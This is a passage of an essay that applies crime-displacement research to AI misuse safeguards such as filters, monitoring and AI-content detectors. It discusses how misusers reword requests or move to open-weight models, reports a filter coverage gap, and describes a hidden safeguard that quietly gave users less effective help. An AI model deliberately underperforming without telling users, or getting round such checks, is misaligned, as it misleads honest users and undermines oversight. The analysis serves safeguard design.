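# How adversaries adapt once they learn how AI safeguards operate

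## Displacement, adaptation and AI safeguards: the basic ideas

Companies that run AI systems try to stop people from using them for fraud, hacking, weapons and other harm. A safeguard is any measure that makes such misuse harder, or easier to catch. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, and build tools that recognise AI-made material. They keep many of the details private, but some get out when an employee leaks a document, a thief copies one, the company publishes a description, or outsiders send enough test requests to work out how a safeguard operates. Criminologists have long studied the same problem in shops, car parks and buses by looking at what offenders do after they encounter a preventive measure and learn something about it.

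Suppose a chatbot provider runs a filter against requests for help with scams, and a document describing what the filter blocks leaks onto a public forum. Three people who have been using the chatbot to write fake flat-rental adverts read it. One didn't know anyone was checking, gets scared and stops. Another sees what the filter catches and asks for the same adverts in a different way. The third decides the chatbot is too much trouble and switches to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or monitoring, so the provider can no longer see what this person does. The harm from the leak depends on how many people respond in each way.

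### What safeguards cost a misuser

A misuse filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put such filters in front of Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, they screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and a flagged prompt either went to a weaker model or was refused. A misuser then has to rephrase, settle for the weaker answer or go elsewhere. If the filter is the only safeguard, he loses only time and effort when he fails, so he can keep trying.

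Monitoring is the review of usage over time, by software or people, that can lead to a warning, a ban or a report. It can catch patterns that a filter misses, since a request that looks innocent alone may look different as the fortieth of its kind from one account. It also requires records, and Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. A misuser risks losing the account or being reported by the provider. That penalty comes late, if it comes at all, so whether it deters him depends heavily on how likely he thinks it is.

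An AI-content detector estimates whether AI made a text, image or recording. Some detectors look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generating system puts into its output, and others work without one. A detector does not stop anyone from making a fake review, but it reduces the reward if the website then removes the review. The person misusing AI must either rework the material until it passes, which takes time, or accept that it may be worthless. The criminologist Ronald Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, describes a similar way of reducing the reward for theft, car radios that need a code before they will play in another car.

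Effort, risk and reward are standard headings in crime prevention. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists them alongside reducing provocations and removing excuses. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether prevention works only by changing offenders' perceptions. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* argues that preventive tactics, insofar as they work, always work this way. In *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), Paul Ekblom, then a researcher at the British Home Office, distinguishes deterrence, which depends on what offenders believe, from objective difficulty, which need not. His example is the armoured glass screen in a bank, which stops even a robber who has given it no thought.

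Ekblom's distinction seems the better guide to AI safeguards. A filter works mostly by blocking requests, whether or not the sender knows it exists. Monitoring that nobody has heard of may catch people, but it deters no one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Expect offenders to react* makes the same point about covert policing, where offenders may carry on because they do not perceive the added risk. Disclosing that monitoring exists could therefore strengthen it, while the details of how a filter works mainly help people who want to get past it.

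### Four things that can become known

"Knowing how a safeguard works" can mean knowing its coverage, its rule, its schedule or the results of test attempts.

Coverage is who or what the safeguard protects. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. Somebody who knew this could have avoided the filter without understanding it, by getting a job with one of the vendors, and Anthropic conceded that a threat actor could probably have done so. The gap seems to have gone largely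 unused. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from its own teams or from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

The rule is what triggers a block, and people can know it in more or less detail. Anthropic has named the topics its filters cover, which tells a misuser roughly what will fail. But to change a request just enough to pass, someone must also know where the line falls within a topic. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers used on people who go to some trouble to change their behaviour and get the result they want, usually assumes those people have this detailed knowledge.

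The schedule is when checks happen. In *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a paper by the European Crime Prevention Network, a pickpocket waits for the police patrol to end before he acts. A filter that runs on every request has no schedule to learn, but monitoring may well have one if staff review accounts on certain days or software searches the logs once a week. Police can make their schedule impossible to learn. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd discuss a proposal by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman to rotate crackdowns at random across times and places, so that offenders never know the current risk and may err on the side of overestimating it.

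A misuser can learn from test attempts without any leaked document. He sends a request, sees whether it passes, changes it and sends it again. A provider can respond by making tests uninformative, as Anthropic did for a while. Fable 5's system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 10 June, described a safeguard, invisible to users, against requests for help in developing frontier language models. The system would give less effective help instead of refusing or switching to another model. Honest users could not have told when this was happening either. After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic announced on 11 June that it would make the safeguard visible, WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

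A provider can also charge for tests of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's help page, the company charges for some refusals that occur before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to refusals involving biology, frontier model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the categories in which the filters least often flag innocent requests.

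The evidence on how offenders react to security measures comes from people who differed widely in what they knew about them. Some knew only that a measure existed, while others knew when checks took place, knew the exact rule, or could test the measure as often as they liked. Findings about drivers who know where the speed cameras are therefore do not automatically apply to attackers who can query a filter repeatedly.

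### Where blocked offending can go

AI safeguards fit fairly well into what criminologists call situational crime prevention. Clarke defines this as measures that reduce opportunities for highly specific forms of crime. These measures manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, so that a wide range of offenders will judge the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. They change the setting but not the offender's character, so the obvious objection is that he will offend somewhere else.

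Displacement is offending that moves because of a preventive measure. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists six forms. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) illustrates five of them using the example of a pickpocket.

| What changes | A pickpocket | A misuser of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Leaves the train station for a bus station | Moves to another provider's chatbot or an open-weight model |
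| Time | Waits for the patrol to end | Holds back until a period of extra monitoring is over |
| Target | Turns from students to elderly people | Sends fake reviews to a site that runs no AI-content detector |
| Method | Distracts victims instead of robbing inattentive ones | Words the request differently |
| Offence | Takes up shoplifting | Gives up on malware and writes scam messages |
| Offender | A newcomer takes over an arrested man's pitch | A newcomer takes over a banned user's customers |

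Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, would not count the last row as displacement. He calls it replacement when a new offender fills the gap, because nobody has moved. The distinction is useful for account bans, since a banned person opening a second account is a different problem from a stranger taking up the same activity.

Guerette calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. Displacement may be benign when a misuser falls back on a much weaker model. If the fallback model is nearly as capable and nobody monitors it, the provider's own misuse figures will improve while the harm continues elsewhere.

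### Fixed drives and weighed choices

How much displacement to expect depends on what one thinks drives offenders. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, described the then conventional view that physical measures merely suppress an impulse to offend, which comes out on some other occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. If offenders do have such a fixed drive, displacement is complete, and prevention moves crime around without reducing its volume. All three of the flat-rental scammers would still be running scams next month, whatever the provider did.

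The rational choice perspective assumes that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly. When a preventive measure makes their preferred crime unattractive, they compare the next best crime with the original and with stopping. They switch only if the alternative offers about the same benefit without a disproportionate rise in risk or effort. Displacement should therefore normally be partial, and reviews of crime-prevention evaluations usually find that it is. Guerette gives the example of a casual shoplifter who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket for the odd item when his local one tightens its security.

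Guerette names motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main influences on whether an offender moves. A career criminal will make the effort to learn a new method, and an addict who needs the money may too, but an opportunist probably will not. Offenders also prefer places, targets and techniques they already know, so displaced crime should tend to stay close to the original.

Many offenders do not calculate much. Ekblom cites interviews with street burglars in St Louis who acted on impulse, often under pressure to pay a debt or buy drugs. Rational choice theory can still hold, because it depends only on Clarke's more modest claim that few offenders are so driven that they must keep up a certain level of crime however difficult or risky it becomes. But some are that driven, and a well-funded group with a single aim may behave much as the fixed-drive view implies. The amount of displacement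 from a safeguard therefore depends on the mix of people it blocks.

Displacement also depends on how easily people can reach a substitute. Ekblom noted in 1997 that information technology makes physical proximity matter less, and an AI misuser, unlike a shoplifter, can switch to another chatbot by opening a browser tab. The remaining obstacles are how much less capable the other model is, how hard it is to set up and how unfamiliar it is to the misuser. Where these are small, rational choice theory itself implies a good deal of displacement.

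### Benefits that spread

A safeguard can also reduce offending beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets, an effect Clarke and Weisburd named diffusion of benefits. They identify two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement, and both involve a mistake by the offender.

In deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk of being caught. One bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, then showed a "video bus" at local schools. The children learned that cameras could identify them, but not how few buses had cameras, so they had reason to behave on every bus. Similarly, a chatbot user who hears of a few bans may assume that somebody reads every conversation.

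Discouragement works by changing how people judge effort and reward, so it can work even when nobody fears arrest. Clarke and Weisburd describe a housing estate where burglars broke in for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Once enough homes no longer had these meters, burglars couldn't count on finding one, so breaking into any house on the estate seemed less worthwhile. Similarly, a user whom a filter has blocked several times may decide the whole service is useless for his purposes, including the parts without a filter.

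Because both mechanisms rest on overestimates, accurate information can undo them. Clarke and Weisburd point out that car owners who advertise a hidden tracking device with a sticker help thieves find unprotected cars. EUCPN accordingly advises towns to publicise new cameras without naming every location, and to keep the timing vague. A leaked list of what an AI provider does not monitor would remove that uncertainty. But a leak would not always help misusers, because an accurate account of the monitoring would raise the estimated risk for anyone who had assumed that nobody was watching.

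### Quick moves and slow arms races

Displacement can happen within hours of a block, but adaptation takes longer. Adaptation means that offenders learn in ways that make a measure less effective over time. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes it as happening to the offender population as a whole. The original offenders may slowly discover new methods, or new people may arrive who are better at finding them. A measure can therefore show little displacement in its first months and still fail in its third year.

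Ekblom (1999), in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, treats short-term shifts in crime as part of a longer arms race. Each side's improvement forces the other to respond, so preventers have to keep improving just to hold their position. His best example is the safe. By about 1900 makers were using manganese steel, which resisted drills. After the First World War the oxyacetylene torch cut through it, so makers added layers of copper to carry the heat away. Safe-crackers turned to the locks, sometimes buying them legitimately and taking them apart to find weaknesses. Diamond-tipped drills later made the walls vulnerable again, until new laminates broke most of the bits and alarms left thieves too little time to work. Most safe-crackers could not afford the equipment and expertise to go on, and the trade virtually died out. An arms race therefore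 does not have to end in the offenders' favour.

In his 1997 paper, Ekblom observes that a few skilled pioneers can work out a method and pass it to a much wider circle of amateurs. Standard products make this worse, because a thief who learns to beat one mass-produced car lock can beat them all. An AI filter applied to millions of users has the same weakness, but its owner, unlike a lock-maker, can change it for everyone at once. When a known way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls, Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Ekblom calls the time before offenders find a way past a new measure its "breathing space", and he expected faster technological change to shorten it.

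More enforcement can sometimes increase misbehaviour. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models a fraudster who can secretly develop a way of hiding and an inspector who can invest in research to recover her ability to detect him. High fines and heavy monitoring make detectable fraud unattractive, which gives the fraudster a reason to hide. Past a certain point, higher fines and heavier monitoring set off an arms race, and the average amount of misbehaviour can go up.

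Ekblom concluded that every individual measure eventually becomes obsolete, and that designers should try to slow the process. Because he expected the internet to spread knowledge of vulnerabilities quickly, he advised them to build measures that stay hard to defeat even when offenders know how they work. His example was encryption, where the method can be public because breaking it takes more computing power than the attacker has.

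## What reviews of crime-prevention evaluations found

If offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, only part of the crime that a measure blocks should reappear elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is one of the most comprehensive checks of this prediction. It started with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. In 102 of these, the evaluators had looked for displacement or diffusion, or had published enough information for others to do so.

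The 102 evaluations produced 574 observations because a single evaluation often allowed several checks, for example by covering two kinds of crime or more than one neighbouring area. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence for each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. This is a fairly weak standard, since a rise in burglary two streets away can meet it even if the burglars are different people.

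Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* splits the observations by form, and the two rates are then no longer similar.

| What could change | Observations (share of all) | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 (47%) | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 (24%) | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
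| Target | 80 (14%) | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 (9%) | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 (5%) | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All forms | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

(The rows add up to 572, two short of the published total.)

Almost half of the observations concern place, the only category in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). The reassuring evidence of diffusion therefore comes largely from studies of whether crime moved to nearby streets. Someone misusing an AI system might instead reword a request or wait for a period of extra monitoring to end. Evaluators seldom looked for these kinds of changes in crime, and they found diffusion less often when they did.

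The rows with fewer cases are weak evidence, though. Eleven cases out of 31 could easily have been seven or fifteen by chance. Evaluators may also have examined timing mainly where they already suspected that offenders were waiting out the patrols, which would raise the rate.

A large evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, found that reductions in crime spread to other offences more often than crime shifted to them. The evaluation covered 383 zones around the programme's neighbourhoods. Between 21% and 25% of the zones showed diffusion to other offences, while at most 5% showed displacement to them. Between places, 23% showed diffusion and 2% showed displacement.

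The cases closest to online fraud are also encouraging. According to the Center, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence of a shift to a range of other conceivable crimes. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s cut crime there, with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other robberies.

### How much of the gain moves

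Counting observations shows how often crime moved, but not how much of it moved. A scheme that stops 40 burglaries in its target area counts as a case of displacement whether one of them moves next door or all 40 do. Guerette and Bowers could estimate the amount for only 13 of their 102 evaluations. They used the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the target area, a buffer area around it where displaced crime is most likely to go, and a control area that the scheme should not affect.

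Call the crime counts in these areas A, B and C, with 0 for the period before the scheme and 1 for the period after it. The quotient is then

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The top line is the change in the buffer area's crime relative to the control area, and the bottom line is the same change for the target area.

Suppose burglaries on a target estate fall from 100 to 60 while those in the surrounding streets rise from 50 to 58, and the control area has 200 burglaries in both periods. The numerator is 58/200 − 50/200, or 0.04, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.20. The quotient is −0.2, which means displacement offset a fifth of the reduction. The estate had 40 fewer burglaries and the surrounding streets had eight more, so the scheme prevented 32 overall.

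A quotient of −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a quotient below −1 means that the two areas together ended up worse off. A positive quotient means that the buffer area also improved, which suggests diffusion. These interpretations hold only if the target area improved relative to the control area. Otherwise, there was no gain to displace, and the sign of the quotient is misleading.

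The result depends heavily on the control area. Suppose burglary there had fallen from 200 to 160 because of a citywide trend, with the other counts unchanged. The expected number of burglaries on the estate without the scheme would then be 80, so the scheme prevented only 20. The expected number in the surrounding streets would be 40, but there were 58, an excess of 18. The quotient becomes −0.9, which means displacement offset nearly all of the scheme's benefit instead of a fifth.

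Small counts also make the quotient hard to interpret. If burglaries occur at random, the difference between yearly counts of 50 and 58 has a standard error of about ten, so a rise of eight could easily be due to chance. The quotient has no simple margin of error that would show this.

In the 13 evaluations, any displacement between places tended to be smaller than the gain, and diffusion was somewhat more likely than displacement. Older reviews reached similar conclusions with cruder methods. Eck (1993) found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies, and Hesseling (1994) found none in 40% of 55. But Eck's "little" could apparently mean any amount smaller than the gain, even displacement that cancelled nine-tenths of it, and most of Hesseling's studies did report some displacement.

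### Asking offenders in Jersey City

Most of these evaluators set out to test whether a scheme worked and considered displacement only as an afterthought. In *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006), Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues designed an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, to measure displacement itself. Police concentrated on two sites, one with a street market in drugs and the other in prostitution, and left the neighbouring buffer areas alone. Researchers made more than 6,000 observations of the streets in both kinds of area, each lasting 20 minutes. These were a better measure than arrests, which tend to rise wherever police spend more time.

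Crime and general disorder fell in the buffer areas too, so crime had not moved nearby. Offenders told the researchers in interviews that they stayed put partly because other offenders controlled the alternative areas, and working there would be dangerous.

Up to 2014, only one other displacement study seems to have included interviews with offenders. It followed a police crackdown on street prostitution in London, and many of the women said they had stopped because the obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth the effort. Burglars seem to be more persistent. Bennett and Wright (1984) asked a sample of them what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43% said they would look for another target. Some others took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

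The interviews make the Jersey City result more believable by showing why people stayed where they were, but they also make it harder to apply elsewhere. Street dealers need customers who know where to find them, and they face violence if they set up on a rival's corner. Someone who switches to an open-weight model faces no such violence, and a scammer's victims don't know or care which model wrote the message. The London women's reason applies better to AI misuse, since some misusers will find switching to the next best model too much trouble.

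### Police operations, small and large

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed police operations in small areas, including extra patrols, crackdowns and problem-oriented policing, in which officers analyse a local problem and design a response to it. The review found 44 usable studies, 16 of which had the counts needed for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results.

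The reviewers measured change with an odds ratio. They divided an area's crime before the operation by its crime afterwards, then divided the result by the same ratio for the control area. An odds ratio above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, than in the control area. In the burglary example where crime in the control area stayed constant, the odds ratio is 1.67 for the estate and 0.86 for the surrounding streets.

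Some studies reported several crimes, periods or buffer areas, so there was more than one way to combine their figures. Using the most favourable figures from each study, Bowers and colleagues got an average of 1.39 for target areas and 1.14 for buffer areas. With the least favourable figures, the averages were 1.15 and 1.04. All of these except the 1.04 were statistically significant. A thousand random combinations produced results in between, showing a clear improvement in the target areas and a slight, uncertain one in the buffer areas. In the five randomised trials, the buffer average was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.33.

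This is decent evidence against large displacement to nearby streets. The evidence for diffusion is weaker, and some of the more detailed findings are weakly supported. For example, Bowers and colleagues concluded that problem-oriented policing spreads benefits more than intensive policing alone, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The buffer average was 1.07 (0.99 to 1.17) for problem-oriented policing and 1.00 (0.96 to 1.10) for intensive policing.

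They also found apparently reliable diffusion among the non-randomised studies in which the target area had improved. Focusing on these studies makes sense, since a scheme that prevents no crime has none to displace. But a local fall in crime unrelated to the police would lower the counts in both the target area and the streets next to it. Selecting studies where the target area improved will therefore include some of these coincidences, which look exactly like diffusion.

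Arrests can also reduce nearby crime without deterring anyone, because a jailed burglar cannot break into the house next door. Bowers and colleagues could not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely to be the whole explanation, because evaluations of situational measures show a similar pattern and those measures mostly don't rely on arrests. Whether arrests explain the reduction matters for account bans, because a ban, unlike jail, leaves the person free to try elsewhere.

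The 44 studies are also biased in the opposite direction, because evaluators checked much more carefully for displacement than for diffusion. They reported displacement in 39% of the studies and diffusion in 43%, but more than half of the studies did not establish whether diffusion occurred, mainly because the evaluators never examined it. The published reports therefore probably leave out some diffusion.

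Studies that check for displaced crime only within a few streets of the target area miss offenders who move across the city. A 2014 review led by the criminologist Cody Telep therefore examined measures covering whole neighbourhoods, cities or states. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that twenty studies in the review had enough data to pool, none of them randomised. The average odds ratio for displacement was 1.069, and the best-case ratio for diffusion of benefits was 1.111. Neither differed significantly from 1, so Telep's team found no sign that crime moved over these longer distances and no firm evidence that benefits spread over them.

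In the most recent synthesis, Abt and colleagues searched for systematic reviews published up to 2023. They found 17 on place-based measures and concluded that such measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. One of the 17 covered 34 studies of problem-oriented policing, in which crime and disorder fell by an average of 34%. Its reviewers found no significant displacement and some evidence that the benefits spread to nearby areas.

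The 17 reviews are weaker support than 17 independent tests would be, because reviews of similar measures often draw on the same studies. The estimated fall in crime, from which any displacement has to be subtracted, can also depend on the statistic used. Braga and Weisburd (2020) pooled 53 studies of hot spots policing, which sends extra officers to the streets with the most crime. The estimated fall was 8.1% with one common measure and 16% with another, which Abt and colleagues consider more credible.

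Abt and colleagues focused mainly on violence between people in public places and excluded reviews that dealt specifically with non-violent crime. This is a serious gap for anyone thinking about fraud, and the largest experiment on displacement suggests that the gap matters.

### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016 Bogotá let researchers randomise its policing on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, that the police had identified as having security problems. For eight months, 756 of them received 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The city assigned 201 segments to better lighting, clean-up and other services, and 75 segments received both treatments. It hired no extra officers, so each patrol spent more of its time on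 two of the roughly 130 segments in its area.

The researchers looked for spillovers on 77,848 other street segments within 250 metres. Because displaced crime might have reached some of the control streets, they grouped those streets by distance from the nearest treated one, tested the closer groups for spillovers, and used the unaffected groups as the control group. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents, in case the extra patrols had changed how often people reported crimes.

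On the treated streets, the two programmes together prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes in eight months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once the researchers included spillovers, their best estimate was that reported crimes in the city had risen by about 800, or 2%. The 90% confidence interval includes zero, so this is not strong evidence of harm. But it appears to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% or 3%, and even a fall of that size would be a disappointing result from nearly doubling patrol time on hundreds of streets.

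Blattman and colleagues estimated that property crimes rose by 990 across the city while violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. They attribute this difference to motive. A thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can steal a phone two streets away, while a man about to start a fight may calm down before he gets that far.

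Blattman and colleagues argue that earlier experiments were too small to detect the kind of spillovers they found in Bogotá. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Some evaluators checked only a block or two around the hot spots, or measured spillovers only after the extra policing had ended. In Bogotá, a net increase of 800 crimes after 100 were prevented implies about 900 additional crimes on nearby streets, or roughly one per 90 streets over eight months. A study with 30 hot spots and a narrow buffer would have no chance of detecting an increase that small.

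The criminologist Wheeler accepts that the earlier studies were probably too small to detect spillovers, but points out that this would not explain why they so often found diffusion. Random error should produce false displacement about as often as false diffusion. Selective publication could cause diffusion to be over-reported, since a police department may prefer to publicise a success, but Bowers and colleagues tested for this and found only a modest effect. Correcting for it lowered their most favourable buffer estimate from 1.15 to 1.10.

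The Bogotá total implies that preventing 100 crimes led to 900 crimes elsewhere. Offenders moving from one street to the next could hardly produce an increase nine times the number of crimes prevented. Either the direct effect was much larger than 100, which its wide margin of error allows, or a good part of the 900 is noise. The contrast between property and violent crime is better supported than the total, and it fits what rational choice theory says about offenders who want money.

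Other research from Latin America tends to support the same conclusion. A large trial of intensive policing in Medellín, Colombia, found small direct effects and no beneficial spillovers, though its margins of error were wide too. In Mexico, Dell (2015) found that drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. Traffickers have a strong, lasting motive and can change their routes.

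The reviews and the Bogotá results can both be roughly right. Extra police attention usually does not push most crime into nearby areas, but that average includes many offences that people commit on impulse or only when it is easy. Some AI misuse is similar. A teenager who asks an image generator for a humiliating picture of a classmate after a quarrel may well drop the idea when a filter blocks the request. People who run scams for a living are after money, as thieves are, so the Bogotá results are the better guide to what they will do.

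### What the evaluators could not see

Evaluators can only find displacement where they have data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose records the evaluator cannot get, or take up crimes that victims rarely report or police rarely detect, such as internet fraud. Displacement may therefore be more common than the reviews found. AI providers similarly lack data on misusers who switch to an open-weight model.

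Even when crime moves only a short distance, evaluations can easily miss it. Evaluators usually counted all the crime in a ring around the target area, although offenders might have moved mainly in one direction, such as towards a shopping street. A small shift is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in crime across a wide ring, but a narrow ring leaves out offenders who went further.

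A bigger weakness is the short time the studies cover. Most compare one period before a scheme with one period after it, and the follow-up is often brief. This design can detect that a pickpocket moved to another station the next morning, but it is poor at detecting adaptation over time.

Evidence on changed methods is also thin, because detecting such a change requires records of how each crime took place, and few evaluators had them. Guerette and Bowers found only 49 checks of this kind and judged that most of the evaluations were badly designed for the purpose. The best exception is a study by Bowers and two colleagues (2004) of gates that closed off the alleys behind terraced houses, a common way in for burglars. Over time, burglars in the area increasingly got in through the front or by other routes. The shift was not immediate, so a short evaluation would have missed it. Burglary in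 the area still fell substantially, because going in by the front door is a worse way to burgle a house. A reworded request to a chatbot may have no such drawback, in which case the misuser would lose little more than the time spent finding it.

The reviews also did not separate offenders who understood a measure from those who had only noticed it. Guerette and Bowers coded what kind of displacement an evaluator had checked for, and Bowers and colleagues coded the type of operation and the size of the area. In most of the schemes, offenders could probably see a change, such as a new lock or more officers on the street, but had little idea how far the protection extended. Clarke and Weisburd argued that diffusion depends on that uncertainty, so the reviews' diffusion figures are likely to be too high for a safeguard whose coverage adversaries have learned.

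Information can also deter offenders. Blattman and colleagues cite a separate randomised trial in Bogotá, in which Nussio and Norza Cespedes (2018) publicised the number of arrests at particular locations. Reports of crimes with a material motive fell at those locations, but reports of crimes of passion did not. The thieves who could be expected to move when a patrol appeared also paid attention to the risk of arrest. But the campaign told them only how many people the police had caught there, not when officers would be elsewhere.

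## Natural experiments in which the safeguard was hidden or known

Occasionally a company or government hides a safeguard completely, or tells everybody about it, for reasons of its own. Researchers can then compare what people did before and after. Nobody assigned the conditions at random, so the results of each natural experiment have rival explanations, but they come closer than the reviews to showing how knowing about a safeguard changes what people do.

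### A tracker that nobody could see

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from NBER, an American economic research organisation, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. Any driver in an American city with the service could buy it, and nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it was installed, so a thief who knew that Lojack operated in Boston still couldn't tell which cars had it.

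Thieves can't tell that a car has a hidden tracker until it is too late, so the tracker does not make them any less likely to pick that car. If car theft falls, everyone who parks in the area benefits equally. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) estimated this shared benefit. It used data from 57 large cities for 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study. The tracking service started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached only 12 markets by the end of 1994, so many cities without it could serve as a comparison.

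After Lojack arrived, car theft in central cities fell by about one theft a year for every three devices installed. The theft rate dropped by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. People who bought Lojack received less than 10% of the total social benefit. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so car thieves did not appear to have switched to them.

These are large effects for a device that only about 2% of cars had after five years. The added risk is small for someone who steals one car for a joyride but, according to the slides, large for a chop shop, a garage that takes stolen cars apart for their parts. If 3% of cars have the tracker and a shop handles 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that none of them has it is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, so there is a 78% chance that at least one will lead the police to the shop. At 100 cars a year, the chance rises to 95%. In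 Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

The declines in individual cities probably overstate what Lojack did. Crime was changing quickly in those years, and carmakers were starting to fit electronic immobilisers. The company also seems to have chosen cities where car theft was common. Cities with Lojack had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 12 across all 57 cities. Unusually high rates tend to fall even without intervention. Ayres and Levitt had data on policing, local economies and the age of the population, which help to rule out some other causes.

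Some of the decline may have come from arrests rather than deterrence, since arrests were three times as common when the stolen car had Lojack. But the police could make these arrests only because thieves kept taking protected cars by mistake. Both deterrence and arrests therefore depended on hiding who had bought Lojack.

### The same tracker, advertised

In Mexico, thieves could easily learn which cars had Lojack and avoid them, although the transmitter was as hard to find inside the car as it was in Boston. Ford made an exclusive agreement to install it free in certain new models sold in certain states, starting with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001. Three states in and around Mexico City followed in 2002, and the programme eventually covered nine models. Ford's dealers ran publicity campaigns about these models.

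In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) studied the programme using Mexican insurers' records of car thefts from January 1999 to December 2004. The records gave each car's model, year of sale and the state where it was stolen, and he used sales figures to calculate the risk of theft. Displaced thefts could have distorted a comparison with states that lacked Lojack, a problem researchers also faced in Bogotá. He therefore used an interrupted time series, comparing each group of cars with its own past to see whether the risk changed when Lojack arrived. He also allowed for existing trends in each state.

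The table shows his estimates. The last column is a rough 95% range calculated from his standard errors.

| Cars | Thefts a year before Lojack | Estimated change | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected models in Lojack states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

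Theft risk fell by 48% for the protected cars. It rose by 52% for the same models in states without Lojack, but from a much lower starting point, so the extra thefts there offset only about 18% of the reduction. Both changes appeared in the programme's first year. Thieves apparently did not go far, since the risk for these models rose by 156% in the nearest third of these states, within about 320 kilometres, while the increases further away were smaller and statistically uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is that chop shops wanted parts for particular models and got them wherever those models were unprotected.

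The 18% figure fits the partial displacement that reviews of crime prevention usually find, but it covers only one of the ways thefts could have moved. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out 165 extra thefts of those models a year in the Lojack states, which would be more than the tracker prevented. Convictions for theft in general rose by around 10% in those states. The rise was not statistically significant, and it could mean either that police caught more car thieves or that thieves had started stealing other things.

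The estimate of displacement also changed between versions of the study. In a 2008 draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro estimated that thefts of protected cars fell by 55% and found that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts prevented. Both versions show that the tracker deterred theft and that some thefts moved, but the amount that moved is much less certain than the 18% figure suggests.

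The draft includes a simple model of why publicity mattered so much. A thief steals a car if

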